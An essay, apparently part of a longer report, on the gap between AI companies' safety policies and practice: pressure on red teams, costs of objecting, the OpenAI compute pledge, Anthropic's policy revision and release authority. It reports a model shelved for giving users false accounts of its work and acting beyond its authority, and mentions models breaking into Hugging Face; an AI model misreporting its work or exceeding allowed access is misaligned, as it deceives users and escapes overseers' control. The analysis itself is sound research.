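Launch pressure can also affect what a company learns about its own product. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who did or supervised red teaming of generative AI. Their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience. Some worked for technology companies or outside contractors, some worked on government projects, and five were university researchers.

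In a red team exercise, the red team attacks and the blue team defends so that the company can learn from the result. Eleven interviewees said that testing started only after developers had built the software, and four said it happened just before public release. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the blue team should win because this would avoid a lot of trouble later.

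Another tester's team worked on weather-prediction software. They first got the system to produce fake disaster reports, which entertained the leaders so much that they considered using them in social media promotion. Then the team broke into the underlying systems and paused the sensors that supplied the AI with data. The defenders could not fix this because the weakness was in the system's basic design. The leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

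A red team looks useful when it finds a flaw that engineers can fix in an afternoon, but a more serious flaw in the architecture is much less welcome because it threatens the launch. A red team that understands this will learn to look for small problems. Executives may then read a reassuring report and approve the launch in good faith, without knowing that anyone discouraged the testers from finding more. Any release policy that depends on tests is vulnerable to this problem.

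The testers were also in a weak position to resist. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and in another case the entire red team was four part-time interns.

These accounts are hard to generalise from. The two testers whose managers wanted the blue team to win were both outsourced red teamers, and contractors may have extra reasons to avoid upsetting people. Not every organisation behaved this way. When users testing an AI therapy product showed signs of distress, its team arranged for a human counsellor to follow up, which the interviewee described as a duty. Ren and colleagues go beyond the earlier studies by giving evidence that incentives can distort a safety test before anyone decides what to do about its results.

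### What it costs to object

If a company has no routine way to stop a launch, someone has to volunteer to try. Sam said that being loud about "putting more brakes on it" was risky because the process didn't provide for it. Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He realised that if a problem appeared close to a launch, he would be the one to see it and would effectively have to become a whistleblower, with no protection. He thought companies put this burden on people who were often too junior to make such decisions.

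Employees have little incentive to object to a launch on safety grounds. An employee who stops a launch and turns out to be wrong has cost her colleagues money and made them miss targets. If she was right, the harm doesn't happen, so her colleagues have only her word that it would have. Everyone who might have been harmed benefits from her objection, but she bears most of the burden.

Eleven of the 26 people interviewed in 2019 did their responsible AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs. Some had trouble fitting this work into their performance reviews. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to launch, and some of these volunteers had risked their career progression. A few interviewees described stress-related difficulties, and some had left their organisations by October 2020, though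 Rakova and colleagues don't say why.

Some employees face more of this risk than others. Ayesha, a woman of colour who had worked at several companies, observed that the people most invested in this work often belonged to marginalised groups, because they had experienced discrimination themselves. She felt she had to speak up when she thought something terrible was happening, and to be diplomatic with colleagues who attacked her for it. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines in 2020. Employees at other companies took her departure as a warning.

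At companies that build the most capable AI, objectors may have more money at stake. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. According to AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in AI, this put about $2 million of his vested shares at risk, or 85% of his family's net worth at the time. Shares could also keep people quiet without any threat. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that employees may censor themselves if a model's release, or a rise in the company's value, acts as a reward for everyone. A safety researcher who delays a launch could then be reducing her colleagues' wealth. The argument is reasonable, but the paper gives no measurements of how often employees censor themselves for this reason.

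Some employees fear losing influence more than losing money. In 2024, Gladstone AI published a report for the US State Department, based on conversations with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) reports that many of those who shared concerns believed going public would probably end their ability to affect important decisions later. An employee who reasons this way can stay silent at every launch because she is saving her influence for a more important one.

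Companies can reduce these risks. OpenAI (2026) has published a Raising Concerns Policy that protects employees' right to raise issues, including those about AI safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published frameworks of 12 developers, and eight scored 10% or less on their commitments to letting staff speak up. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, arguably made the strongest commitments. The grades are for documents, so a low one doesn't prove that employees are afraid. Even a good policy may protect an employee's job without making her manager more willing to include her in meetings.

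### Competition between leaders

Leaders could fix much of this by moving deadlines and changing what they reward, but their own incentives often discourage them from doing so. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that managers at leading AI companies probably put short-term revenue growth ahead of long-term safety. Many of these companies were startups making enormous losses, so their managers had to worry about survival as well as beating rivals.

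Competition can stop a company from adopting a safeguard even when all the companies would be better off if they all adopted it. Suppose two companies, Larch and Maple, sell similar models and are considering the same safeguard.

- Running it costs each company $50 million a year.
- A company that adopts it alone loses $60 million a year in profit to its rival, because its model becomes slower and refuses more requests.
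- An accident at either company would bring public anger and strict new rules for both. Each company's safeguard therefore saves $40 million a year in expected losses for itself, and another $40 million for its rival.

If Larch and Maple both adopt the safeguard, each gains $80 million and pays $50 million, so each is $30 million better off. If only Larch adopts it, Larch gains $40 million, pays $50 million and loses $60 million in business, which leaves it $70 million worse off. Maple gains $40 million from Larch's safeguard and $60 million from the customers Larch loses.

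| Yearly result, in $ million | Maple adopts | Maple doesn't adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Larch adopts | Larch +30, Maple +30 | Larch −70, Maple +100 |
| Larch doesn't adopt | Larch +100, Maple −70 | Larch 0, Maple 0 |

Larch and Maple face a prisoner's dilemma. Both are better off if both adopt the framework than if neither does. But if Maple adopts it, Larch makes $100 million by holding out and $30 million by adopting too. If Maple doesn't adopt it, Larch makes nothing by holding out and loses $70 million by adopting alone. Larch does better by holding out in either case, and so does Maple.

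More generally, let c be the cost of running the safeguard, s the profit that a lone adopter loses to its rival, and b the amount that one company's safeguard saves each of them. A company acting in its own interest will adopt the safeguard only if b > c + s, but both are better off adopting together whenever 2b > c. Reducing the running cost from $50 million to $5 million doesn't solve the problem here, because b ($40 million) is still less than c + s ($5 million + $60 million). Researchers would also have to reduce s, for example by making the safeguard faster or less likely to refuse harmless requests.

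The value of b depends on where an executive thinks the danger comes from. If she thinks the main danger is that her own model could ruin the company or kill her, she should put b in the billions and adopt the safeguard whatever her rival does. People who think that invention is the hard part of alignment would probably raise this case as an objection. But if she thinks a careless rival will cause the same disaster anyway, her own safeguard saves her much less, and b may be small even though she is terrified.

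The value of s is just as uncertain. Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its pause in November 2026, so investors may sometimes reward the company that goes first. Larch and Maple will also compete at many launches, so each could promise to keep the safeguard for as long as the other does. This only works if each can tell what the other is doing, which they can't learn from each other's policy documents.

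Regulation changes companies' incentives, but if regulators punish only the worst offender, each company needs only to be slightly better than the worst. An engineer at a Chinese e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that her company wouldn't be the least compliant on AI safety, but would "aim to be the second least". She said that being the safest would mean sacrificing customer experience. She was speaking only about AI-generated content at her own company, but any company that measures itself against its weakest rival can lower its standards whenever that rival does.

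### Do these findings apply to frontier laboratories?

The main objection to this evidence is that most of it doesn't come from people working on alignment at frontier laboratories, the companies building the most capable models. The American interviewees mostly worked on fairness at large product companies before 2023. Ruster (2025), in *Responsible AI Practices*, reviewed the research on responsible AI and found that a lack of power to act and organisational culture were common barriers, which suggests that the earlier findings weren't isolated. But more research on responsible AI won't by itself show whether those findings apply to alignment work at frontier laboratories.

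There are good reasons to expect alignment work to fare differently from ethics work. An unfair advertising system mostly hurts people outside the company, while an AI system that escapes its developer's control could destroy the developer. Alignment researchers are also often skilled in the machine learning that the company sells, which probably earns them more respect from engineers than a visiting ethicist gets. The engineers in the earlier interviews kept asking whether they had to score 80% or 85%, and the ethics staff often had no clear answer. Frontier companies publish capability thresholds that give engineers a target, so this part of the metrics problem may be smaller there.

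Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) provide some of the best recent evidence in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025, including seven current and four former employees of frontier companies. They asked about AI systems that do AI research, which most participants considered a severe risk.

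The interviews support the transfer where money is concerned. In ten of the 25, researchers gave financial pressure as a reason companies would release powerful models to the public, and some thought no developer could afford to hold back while its competitors released theirs. A startup founder said holding a model back is expensive and the laboratories need to "raise another $20 billion every year". The conflict between commercial incentives and safety came up in only three interviews as a reason to worry about automated AI research, although the interviewers weren't asking how companies treat their safety staff.

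Rakova and colleagues had heard that responsible AI could be a "taboo topic", but the interviews with frontier-company employees suggest more openness. The employees all reported regular internal discussions of AI that improves itself, and they said that these discussions were encouraged. One was impressed that leaders brought up the risks themselves. The academics, rather than the employees, worried about looking like crackpots.

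This difference is real, but talking about a risk is much easier than delaying a launch because of it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, argues that a good safety culture can make it acceptable for a junior employee to overrule a senior one, but that whether this changes the system depends on authority, incentives and how the organisation makes decisions. The interviews by Field and colleagues show that people can raise the subject, but they don't show what happens to someone who raises it in the week before a release.

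Perrigo's account of the Gladstone report describes one employee who attributed a laboratory's lax approach to safety to its wish not to slow down. One of the report's authors said that some employees were extremely worried about "how the incentives for management translate into key decisions". The authors chose these anonymous remarks for a report recommending strong government action, so the remarks show that some employees had such concerns in 2024, but not how many.

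Events in 2026 suggest that objecting may have become easier. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies, including senior researchers, signed a letter in July as concern about AI risks grew. But signing a letter with many colleagues is much safer than being the only person who wants to stop a launch. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns is therefore more relevant, though it came during intense public scrutiny.

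Launch pressure probably applies most directly to frontier companies, because they depend on revenue and investors at least as much as the older companies did. Objecting is probably risky there too, with shares and lost influence mattering more than at the older companies and ridicule mattering less. The effect of reorganisations at frontier laboratories is unclear, since none of these sources examines it.

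Better evidence would come from asking alignment staff when they first see a new model, who controls the compute for their tests, and whether anyone they know has gained or lost a promotion by delaying a release. Surveys of companies can't replace this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) includes 16 survey questions about whistleblowing policies, but a company can describe an excellent policy that its staff don't trust. AIWI and Coventry University have designed an anonymous survey for employees of six frontier developers. It asks about barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns, and AIWI has promised to publish a report. This survey asks employees directly, although its respondents will be volunteers, and people with a grievance may be keener to answer.

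## Why published safety policy and actual practice come apart

Companies with these incentives still publish safety policies, some long and detailed. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained why an organisation might have a policy that it doesn't follow. Regulators, funders and the public expect certain formal structures, and an organisation gains legitimacy by having them. But following a policy that satisfies outsiders may interfere with its daily work. The organisation can keep the policy and carry on working as before by separating the two, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

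In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali and colleagues illustrate the theory with a school. A principal introduces a scheme to improve teaching, but she is rarely in the classroom, so she doesn't see whether teachers follow it. Even if they do, the school may play down measures of achievement, so nobody can tell whether the scheme helped the pupils. Both problems can arise when the principal believes in her scheme and the teachers are doing their best.

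### Policies that people ignore and policies that don't work

In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell gave separate names to two problems. In policy–practice decoupling, people don't carry out the policy. In means–ends decoupling, they carry it out, but it does little to achieve its purpose.

Suppose an AI company called Hazel promises that outside testers will have two weeks with every new model before release. If its product teams launch most models as "previews" and treat previews as exempt, Hazel's practice doesn't match its policy. If every model gets its two weeks, but the testers receive a version without the web browser and coding tools that customers will use, Hazel has kept its promise but learned little about its product. The Chinese red team exercise in which a manager hinted that the defenders should win was a real case of this second problem, called means–ends decoupling,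 because the organisation held the exercise but the manager didn't want it to find much.

Bromley and Powell thought demands for transparency were making means–ends decoupling more common. An organisation that ignores its own policy now looks immoral if outsiders find out, so it has good reason to follow the policy whether or not the policy works. They expected the problem to be worst where results are hard to measure, where people inside the organisation champion an outside cause, and where outsiders make many conflicting demands. Ali and colleagues thought AI ethics fitted this description. Alignment probably fits it even better, since nobody can count the disasters a safeguard prevented.

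This affects how much credit a company should get for using a framework in its daily work. Microsoft's 2,500 review cases are good evidence that its reviews take place, but the count doesn't measure whether they change anything. The approval rule that developers added to Copilot Cowork is better evidence that reviews have an effect, although it is only one case.

Companies can also create safety jobs for show. Ali and colleagues suggest that ethics workers may have received so little authority and money because their companies intended the role to be symbolic. An outsider who judges a company's commitment to safety by its number of safety employees could therefore be misled.

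Decoupling can look like several other things from outside, and Hazel's promise shows the differences.

| What Hazel does | What this is |
|---|---|
| Announces test results for tests it knows nobody ran | Lying |
| Lets product teams skip the tests and leaves the promise on its website | Policy–practice decoupling |
| Runs the tests in a way that can't find much | Means–ends decoupling |
| Announces that testing will now take one week, and explains why | Open revision |
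| Tests as well as anyone knows how and misses a flaw | Honest failure |

Decoupling differs from lying because it can happen without anyone knowing that the published statement is false. The person who wrote the promise and the person who schedules launches may never have discussed it. Decoupling can become lying, for instance if an executive learns about the skipped tests and then repeats the promise to a customer.

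Honest failure is harder to separate from means–ends decoupling, because in both cases a test missed something. What the company does next helps distinguish them. A company that wants its test to work will check whether the test catches known problems and change it if it doesn't.

Revising a safety policy openly is honest, but it doesn't necessarily make anyone safer, because a company can avoid ever breaking a rule by relaxing each one the week before it would apply.

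### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company made an unusually specific promise to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

Most people understood the pledge in simpler terms. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, wrote on Twitter that 20% of compute was "not a small amount", as AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) reported. The South China Morning Post described the pledge as 20% of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which seems to include future purchases.

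OpenAI had promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, and it hadn't said when it would provide it. To see how much these terms matter, suppose it had secured 100 units by then, so the promise was worth 20. Suppose also that, with later purchases, it used 50 units in the first year and doubled its use every year after that. The percentages below are shares of the compute used each year.

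| Year | Compute used | Promise kept evenly | Promise kept late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 units (10%) | 1 unit (2%) |
| 2 | 100 | 5 units (5%) | 1 unit (1%) |
| 3 | 200 | 5 units (2.5%) | 1 unit (0.5%) |
| 4 | 400 | 5 units (1.25%) | 17 units (4.25%) |

Both schedules fully meet the promise, yet alignment research gets less than 3% of the 750 units the company uses over the four years. The numbers are invented, but the same effect occurs at any fast-growing company. In early 2025, someone commenting on *Ten people on the inside* guessed that 3% of a laboratory's compute was probably more than OpenAI's entire pledge.

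Less than a year after the announcement, Sutskever and Leike had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team, which then had about 25 members. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024), six people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to the promised share. OpenAI allocated compute every quarter, and the team got far less than 20%. Researchers could also request "flex" compute between allocations, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. The team still published research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

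According to this source, nobody had set out how to calculate the 20%. The team never learned whether it meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1 or 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth. This looks like a clear case of decoupling, because OpenAI had a public four-year pledge and a private budget that it reset every three months, and apparently no rule connected the two.

Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, and people close to a disbanded team have reason to feel resentful. But they agreed on the central point, and Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". They disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days, while one said it had been there from the start. If the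 five are right, OpenAI may have meant to keep the promise until the team lost its only member with enough influence to argue for it, but if the trouble was there from the start, OpenAI never budgeted for the promise.

OpenAI didn't comment on Kahn's article, but it replied to a similar challenge that summer. In the Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI*, five senators asked about the company's safety practices, including what percentage of its computing resources was going to safety research if it wasn't keeping its pledge. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that the company would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He also wrote that OpenAI had always intended the compute for safety work across the company, not for one team. Altman posted the same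 interpretation, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers*. In his answer on the pledge, Kwon didn't say how much OpenAI had spent so far.

The reply is partly right. In the announcement, OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but said that it expected many teams to contribute, so it hadn't strictly promised the compute to Superalignment. But it had promised the compute to "superintelligence alignment", and it described its work on the safety of current models, including misuse, bias and disinformation, as additional to that. Altman's 2024 phrase, "safety efforts across the entire company", would cover this additional work too. If OpenAI counts the compute it uses to stop ChatGPT from giving dangerous advice, it greatly changes what it promised and makes the pledge much easier to keep.

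In 2026 the New Yorker put the team's share at around 1 to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware, according to a summary by the newsletter Tech Brew. Even this doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its commitment, because a company that planned to provide most of the compute late in the four years would have similar figures, and the four years don't end until July 2027. It does show a wide gap between what OpenAI let people believe and what it did while the team existed. There is no good evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended this gap in July 2023, so "decoupling" fits the known facts better than "lying". OpenAI could settle most of the argument by publishing how much compute it had secured by July 2023 and how much of that has since gone to superintelligence alignment.

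### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic changed its policy in public. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out the safeguards required at each level of AI capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level and the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

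The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two lists of safeguards, one that the company plans to adopt whatever its rivals do and one that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic states that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own. For some risks, the lists differ widely. If an AI system could help a moderately resourced team with expert backing make new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong argument that attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, even by stealing the model. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon and advise policymakers on them.

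Anthropic (2026) defended the change with four reasons.

- The danger to society depends on every developer. If one company pauses and the others don't, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier.
- The capability levels turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that it is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still unclear. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.
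- Governments acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and American policy turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- Some later safeguards may be impossible for a single company. The research institute RAND describes its highest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible" and expects that meeting it will need help from the national security community.

Anthropic's argument about competitors extends the Larch and Maple problem. Larch held out because adopting a safeguard alone would cost it money, and Anthropic claims that pausing alone could also leave the world less safe. This could be true, but a company that didn't want to pause would also want to believe it. Whether it is true depends on how much Anthropic's presence at the frontier improves what other companies do, which nobody has measured and Anthropic is badly placed to judge. Anthropic has added some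 commitments that apply only when it can be confident that other developers are doing the same. These are a reasonable response to a prisoner's dilemma if Anthropic can find out what its rivals are doing.

Anthropic's own history is the best argument for its old policy. The company credits the policy with pushing it to build its classifiers against weapons questions, and says it put the wider set of safeguards for that level in place in May 2025 at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original policy. The firm commitment worked while compliance was affordable, and Anthropic withdrew it when the next level looked extremely expensive or impossible. This is roughly what the five premises imply, even for a company that takes the risks seriously. Impossibility is a better excuse than expense, but it applies most clearly to the highest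 safeguards, and a promise to pause was meant for exactly the case in which the safeguards weren't ready.

The timing also counts against Anthropic. It had promised to pause regardless of what rivals did, and it withdrew that promise before anyone could see whether it would keep it. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would pause while less careful companies raced ahead, had "not yet arisen". Such a promise is most valuable in that situation, because a company is much less tempted to continue when everyone else has stopped.

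*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving the personal views of someone at Anthropic, anticipated that people would be upset about the revision. It says that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post also concedes that it was easy to think the policy was binding. The warning makes it hard to accuse Anthropic of breaking its word, but readers who knew about it should never have fully trusted the commitments, and Anthropic gained a good deal of goodwill from people who did trust them.

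This was open revision, by the distinctions drawn for Hazel. Anthropic announced the change, gave its reasons and said which parts of its original plan had failed. It also keeps a public list of every version, with marked-up copies of the three further revisions it made between April and May 2026. Anthropic says it considered defining the next levels of safeguards so that they would be easy to meet, but decided this would undermine the policy's purpose. Doing so would have been means–ends decoupling, which outsiders would have found much harder to notice.

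A company can close the gap between policy and practice by changing its practice or by requiring less of itself in the policy, and Anthropic has done some of the second. Its new safety goals are "not hard commitments", and it will grade its own progress towards them. It has promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. These reports will make it easier to see how far Anthropic's safeguards fall short of what it recommends for the industry, but the policy no longer obliges the company to stop if they do.

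Nine months later, Anthropic did hold back its new models and delay its next training run, while under considerable outside pressure. Anyone relying on the text of its policy would have expected a pause before February 2026, not after.

### The release that OpenAI gave up

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns is the best evidence that safety rules can hold even when a launch is close. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company had planned to release the model in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. The model wrote better than its predecessors and could do more of a long task without human help, according to *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (InfoCity, 2026).

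OpenAI shelved the release of a model after internal tests in which it gave users false accounts of what it had and hadn't done more often than the previous version did. The model could also begin work without asking permission, and it tried to use outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short on staying within its authority and on reporting its work to the user.

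A safety policy constrains a company only if its tests can produce unwelcome results, its staff report those results, and someone is willing to give up a launch because of them. OpenAI met all three conditions in September 2026. The testers in China whose leaders ordered them to stop attacking had found equally unwelcome flaws, but no one in their organisation was willing to give up a launch.

The case is less helpful on whether published rules bind companies. The capability thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concern severe harms, whereas Jain's complaints were about how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved in ordinary work. Jain also said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off, which sounds more like a judgement than a fixed pass mark. The company acted on its tests, but the episode doesn't show that a published threshold forced it to.

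A dispute that July concerned the thresholds more directly. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, reported that outside experts thought the models that had broken into Hugging Face might have entered a risk category so dangerous that OpenAI's own policy called for temporary measures. As at Anthropic, the difficult question was whether a model had crossed the threshold, and the company answering it would also have to bear the consequences.

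Shelving the model was probably a smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than it first appears. Customers would soon have noticed an assistant that lied about its work and exceeded its instructions, so this kind of alignment was partly in OpenAI's commercial interest. OpenAI also hasn't discarded the model. According to InfoCity, it plans to study the causes of the problems and use the same base for further training and for new models in the GPT-6 series. A stricter test would be whether OpenAI would shelve a model that customers love because of a flaw they would never notice.

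### Scoring companies against their promises

A few cases can't show how often companies keep their promises, so researchers have tried scoring many companies at once. The most direct attempt is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen companies had made eight commitments, including testing their systems before release and preventing the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The researchers turned these commitments into a detailed scoring guide and gave each company points for what it had publicly disclosed.

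OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average score for protecting model weights was just 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company with excellent security gets zero if it publishes nothing about it, though it may be withholding details that could help thieves. Another could score well by publishing a good description of security rules that its engineers ignore. Decoupling produces this kind of gap between documents and conduct, so a method based on documents will tend to miss it. OpenAI, for example, ranked first a year after the dispute over Superalignment's compute, which the White House commitments didn't cover.

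In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts grades companies on public evidence and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the summer 2025 edition, no company got better than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for preventing AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, even though several expected to build AGI within a decade. The panel can notice a poor plan that a checklist would accept. But it grades companies against its own idea of good practice, not just against what they promised, and another panel might be more lenient. The grades also depend partly on companies describing themselves accurately in the questionnaire.

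The Anthropic case illustrates a problem with both methods. A company scored only on whether it keeps its promises can improve its score by promising less, while a company scored only on how ambitious its promises are gets credit even if it doesn't keep them. Anyone using such a score needs to know which of these it measures.

Auditors can sometimes see what companies do after publishing their policies. In a 2022 survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, which Ali and colleagues cite, 80% of the algorithm auditors who responded had made recommendations that weren't implemented. This figure doesn't show how often companies ignore recommendations, because an auditor counts towards the 80% if even one of hers was ignored. If an auditor makes 20 recommendations in her career, and companies carry out each with a probability of 92%, the chance that they carry out all 20 is 0.92²⁰, or about 19%,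 so around 81% of such auditors would report at least one failure. The survey result is also compatible with companies ignoring most recommendations.

It would be more useful to know what share of serious recommendations companies carry out, and whether that share falls when a recommendation would delay a launch. Some recommendations are mistaken or out of proportion to the problem, and a company that declines one of these hasn't separated its practice from its published policy.

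### When the policy was mostly a signal

A former OpenAI researcher made a more fundamental objection in the comments on *Ten people on the inside*. He thought it was really hard to know which safety policies to put in place, and wrote that many of those that he and other safety advocates had pushed for were "mostly kayfabe", a professional wrestling term for treating staged fights as real. He meant that the policies were valuable mainly as costly signals of a company's concern, rather than for their direct effect on safety. If he is right, a company that drops such a policy may have lost very little, and the researchers who feel betrayed may have been defending something largely symbolic.

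He did make exceptions. There were a few measures that he really wished OpenAI would take for their own sake, most clearly better security.

The objection is strong against anyone who treats every abandoned rule as a disaster. Anthropic's trouble with biological tests supports it, because the company set a threshold in good faith and then couldn't tell whether its models had reached it. Keeping a rule like that unchanged could take effort away from more useful work, and revising it openly is better than pretending to follow it.

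Even if a safety policy is only a signal, it loses its value when the company doesn't follow it. A company that hires a safety team and announces its compute budget shows outsiders something about its priorities, because an indifferent company wouldn't give up the compute. If the company can make the announcement and keep the compute, an indifferent company can do the same, and outsiders learn nothing from it. Broken promises also make honest signals harder to send, since fewer people will believe the next company that pledges 20% of its compute to safety.

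The difficulty of writing good rules explains much of what happened at Anthropic, where the science of testing was too weak to give a clear answer, but it explains very little about OpenAI's 20% pledge. OpenAI needed no new science to specify the number of processor hours, which teams could use them and when. It left these details vague, which let its executives decide each quarter what the promise meant.

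## Who can require a safety measure, and what can be done without that authority

The third premise is that safety staff lack the authority to impose a framework on colleagues who don't want it. Most people who object to a launch can't stop it, but whether the premise holds at a particular company depends on which of four powers its safety staff have.

- Advice means giving an opinion that the decision-maker may ignore without saying why.
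- Review means that a launch has to wait until someone has examined the model and written down what they found. Executives can still launch, whatever the findings are.
- A veto means that a refusal stops the launch unless a superior overturns it.
- Control of a budget means deciding how to spend money, staff time and compute without asking first.

Release authority is the recognised power to delay, change or stop the training or launch of a model. A veto confers this authority, but a budget or a purely advisory or review role does not. A veto is still of little use to a team that lacks the resources to run the tests that would justify using it. OpenAI's Superalignment team never really controlled its budget and had to wait for its compute every quarter.

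### How a launch decision reaches safety staff

Aspen, an invented company with 2,000 employees, plans to release a new model in September.

1. In January, the chief executive and the finance director divide up the year's compute. The head of safety has asked for 5% and gets 2%.
2. In March, researchers start training the model. Safety staff get an early version in May and use it to prepare their tests.
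3. In July, the product director sets the launch for 15 September, and the sales team promises the model to a large customer by that date.
4. In August, safety staff spend three weeks testing the finished model and find that it is much better at hacking than its predecessor.
5. A review group of eight senior employees, two of them from safety, reads the results and recommends a month's delay to build a stronger filter.
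6. The chief executive reads a two-page summary, listens to the product director and decides to launch on time with a weaker filter. A committee of the board hears about it at its next meeting.

Aspen launches no model without a safety review. Its safety staff did competent work, and senior people read it. But the safety staff had no say over the launch date and little over the compute, which determined how much they could test and how expensive a delay would be. The board committee could have stopped the launch, but it would have had to learn about the problem before 15 September, and it relied on the chief executive to tell it.

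Even a weak veto is probably much more effective than well-argued advice. Suppose instead that Aspen's head of safety had a veto that the chief executive could overturn. If the chief executive did nothing, the launch would be delayed. To launch on time, she would have to overturn a written refusal under her own name, and explain her decision later if something went wrong. An executive who would happily leave advice unanswered might not want to do that.

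### Who holds the power at real companies

OpenAI's arrangements in 2025 were quite similar to Aspen's. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group, appointed by OpenAI's leadership, reviews the evidence about a model's dangers and recommends what to do. The group cannot require a safety measure, because the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk, and can do so without waiting for the group.

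OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose decisions it would oversee. He left that September, when OpenAI made the committee independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and said that it could delay a release until the company had dealt with its safety concerns. This gives the committee real authority over releases, although the board chooses its members and could presumably overrule them. In late 2025, the Associated Press asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one. He declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential.

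A lack of known refusals could mean that the committee is too weak or too poorly informed to refuse anything. It could also mean that teams take the committee's power seriously and fix whatever they expect it to object to before they ask for approval. Outsiders could begin to tell which explanation is right if OpenAI published how often teams changed or postponed a launch after the committee asked questions. This would reveal much less than publishing the committee's proceedings.

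OpenAI chose to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but that doesn't show that its safety staff could have held the model back if executives had disagreed.

Under the versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied in 2025, a responsible scaling officer had to approve the relevant decisions about training and releasing models. The officer also received staff reports of possible breaches and oversaw whether the policy had enough resources. The officer and the chief executive together made the most important judgements, which were whether a model had reached a new level of danger and whether its safeguards were good enough. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. There is no widely known case of the officer refusing a launch that the chief executive wanted.

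The first two people to hold this post, Sam McCandlish and then Jared Kaplan, were Anthropic co-founders. A founder can say no to a product director much more easily than an ordinary safety researcher can, so choosing founders probably made the post stronger. But both were already part of Anthropic's leadership, and a company whose leaders don't prioritise safety could create the same post and fill it with someone who shares their view.

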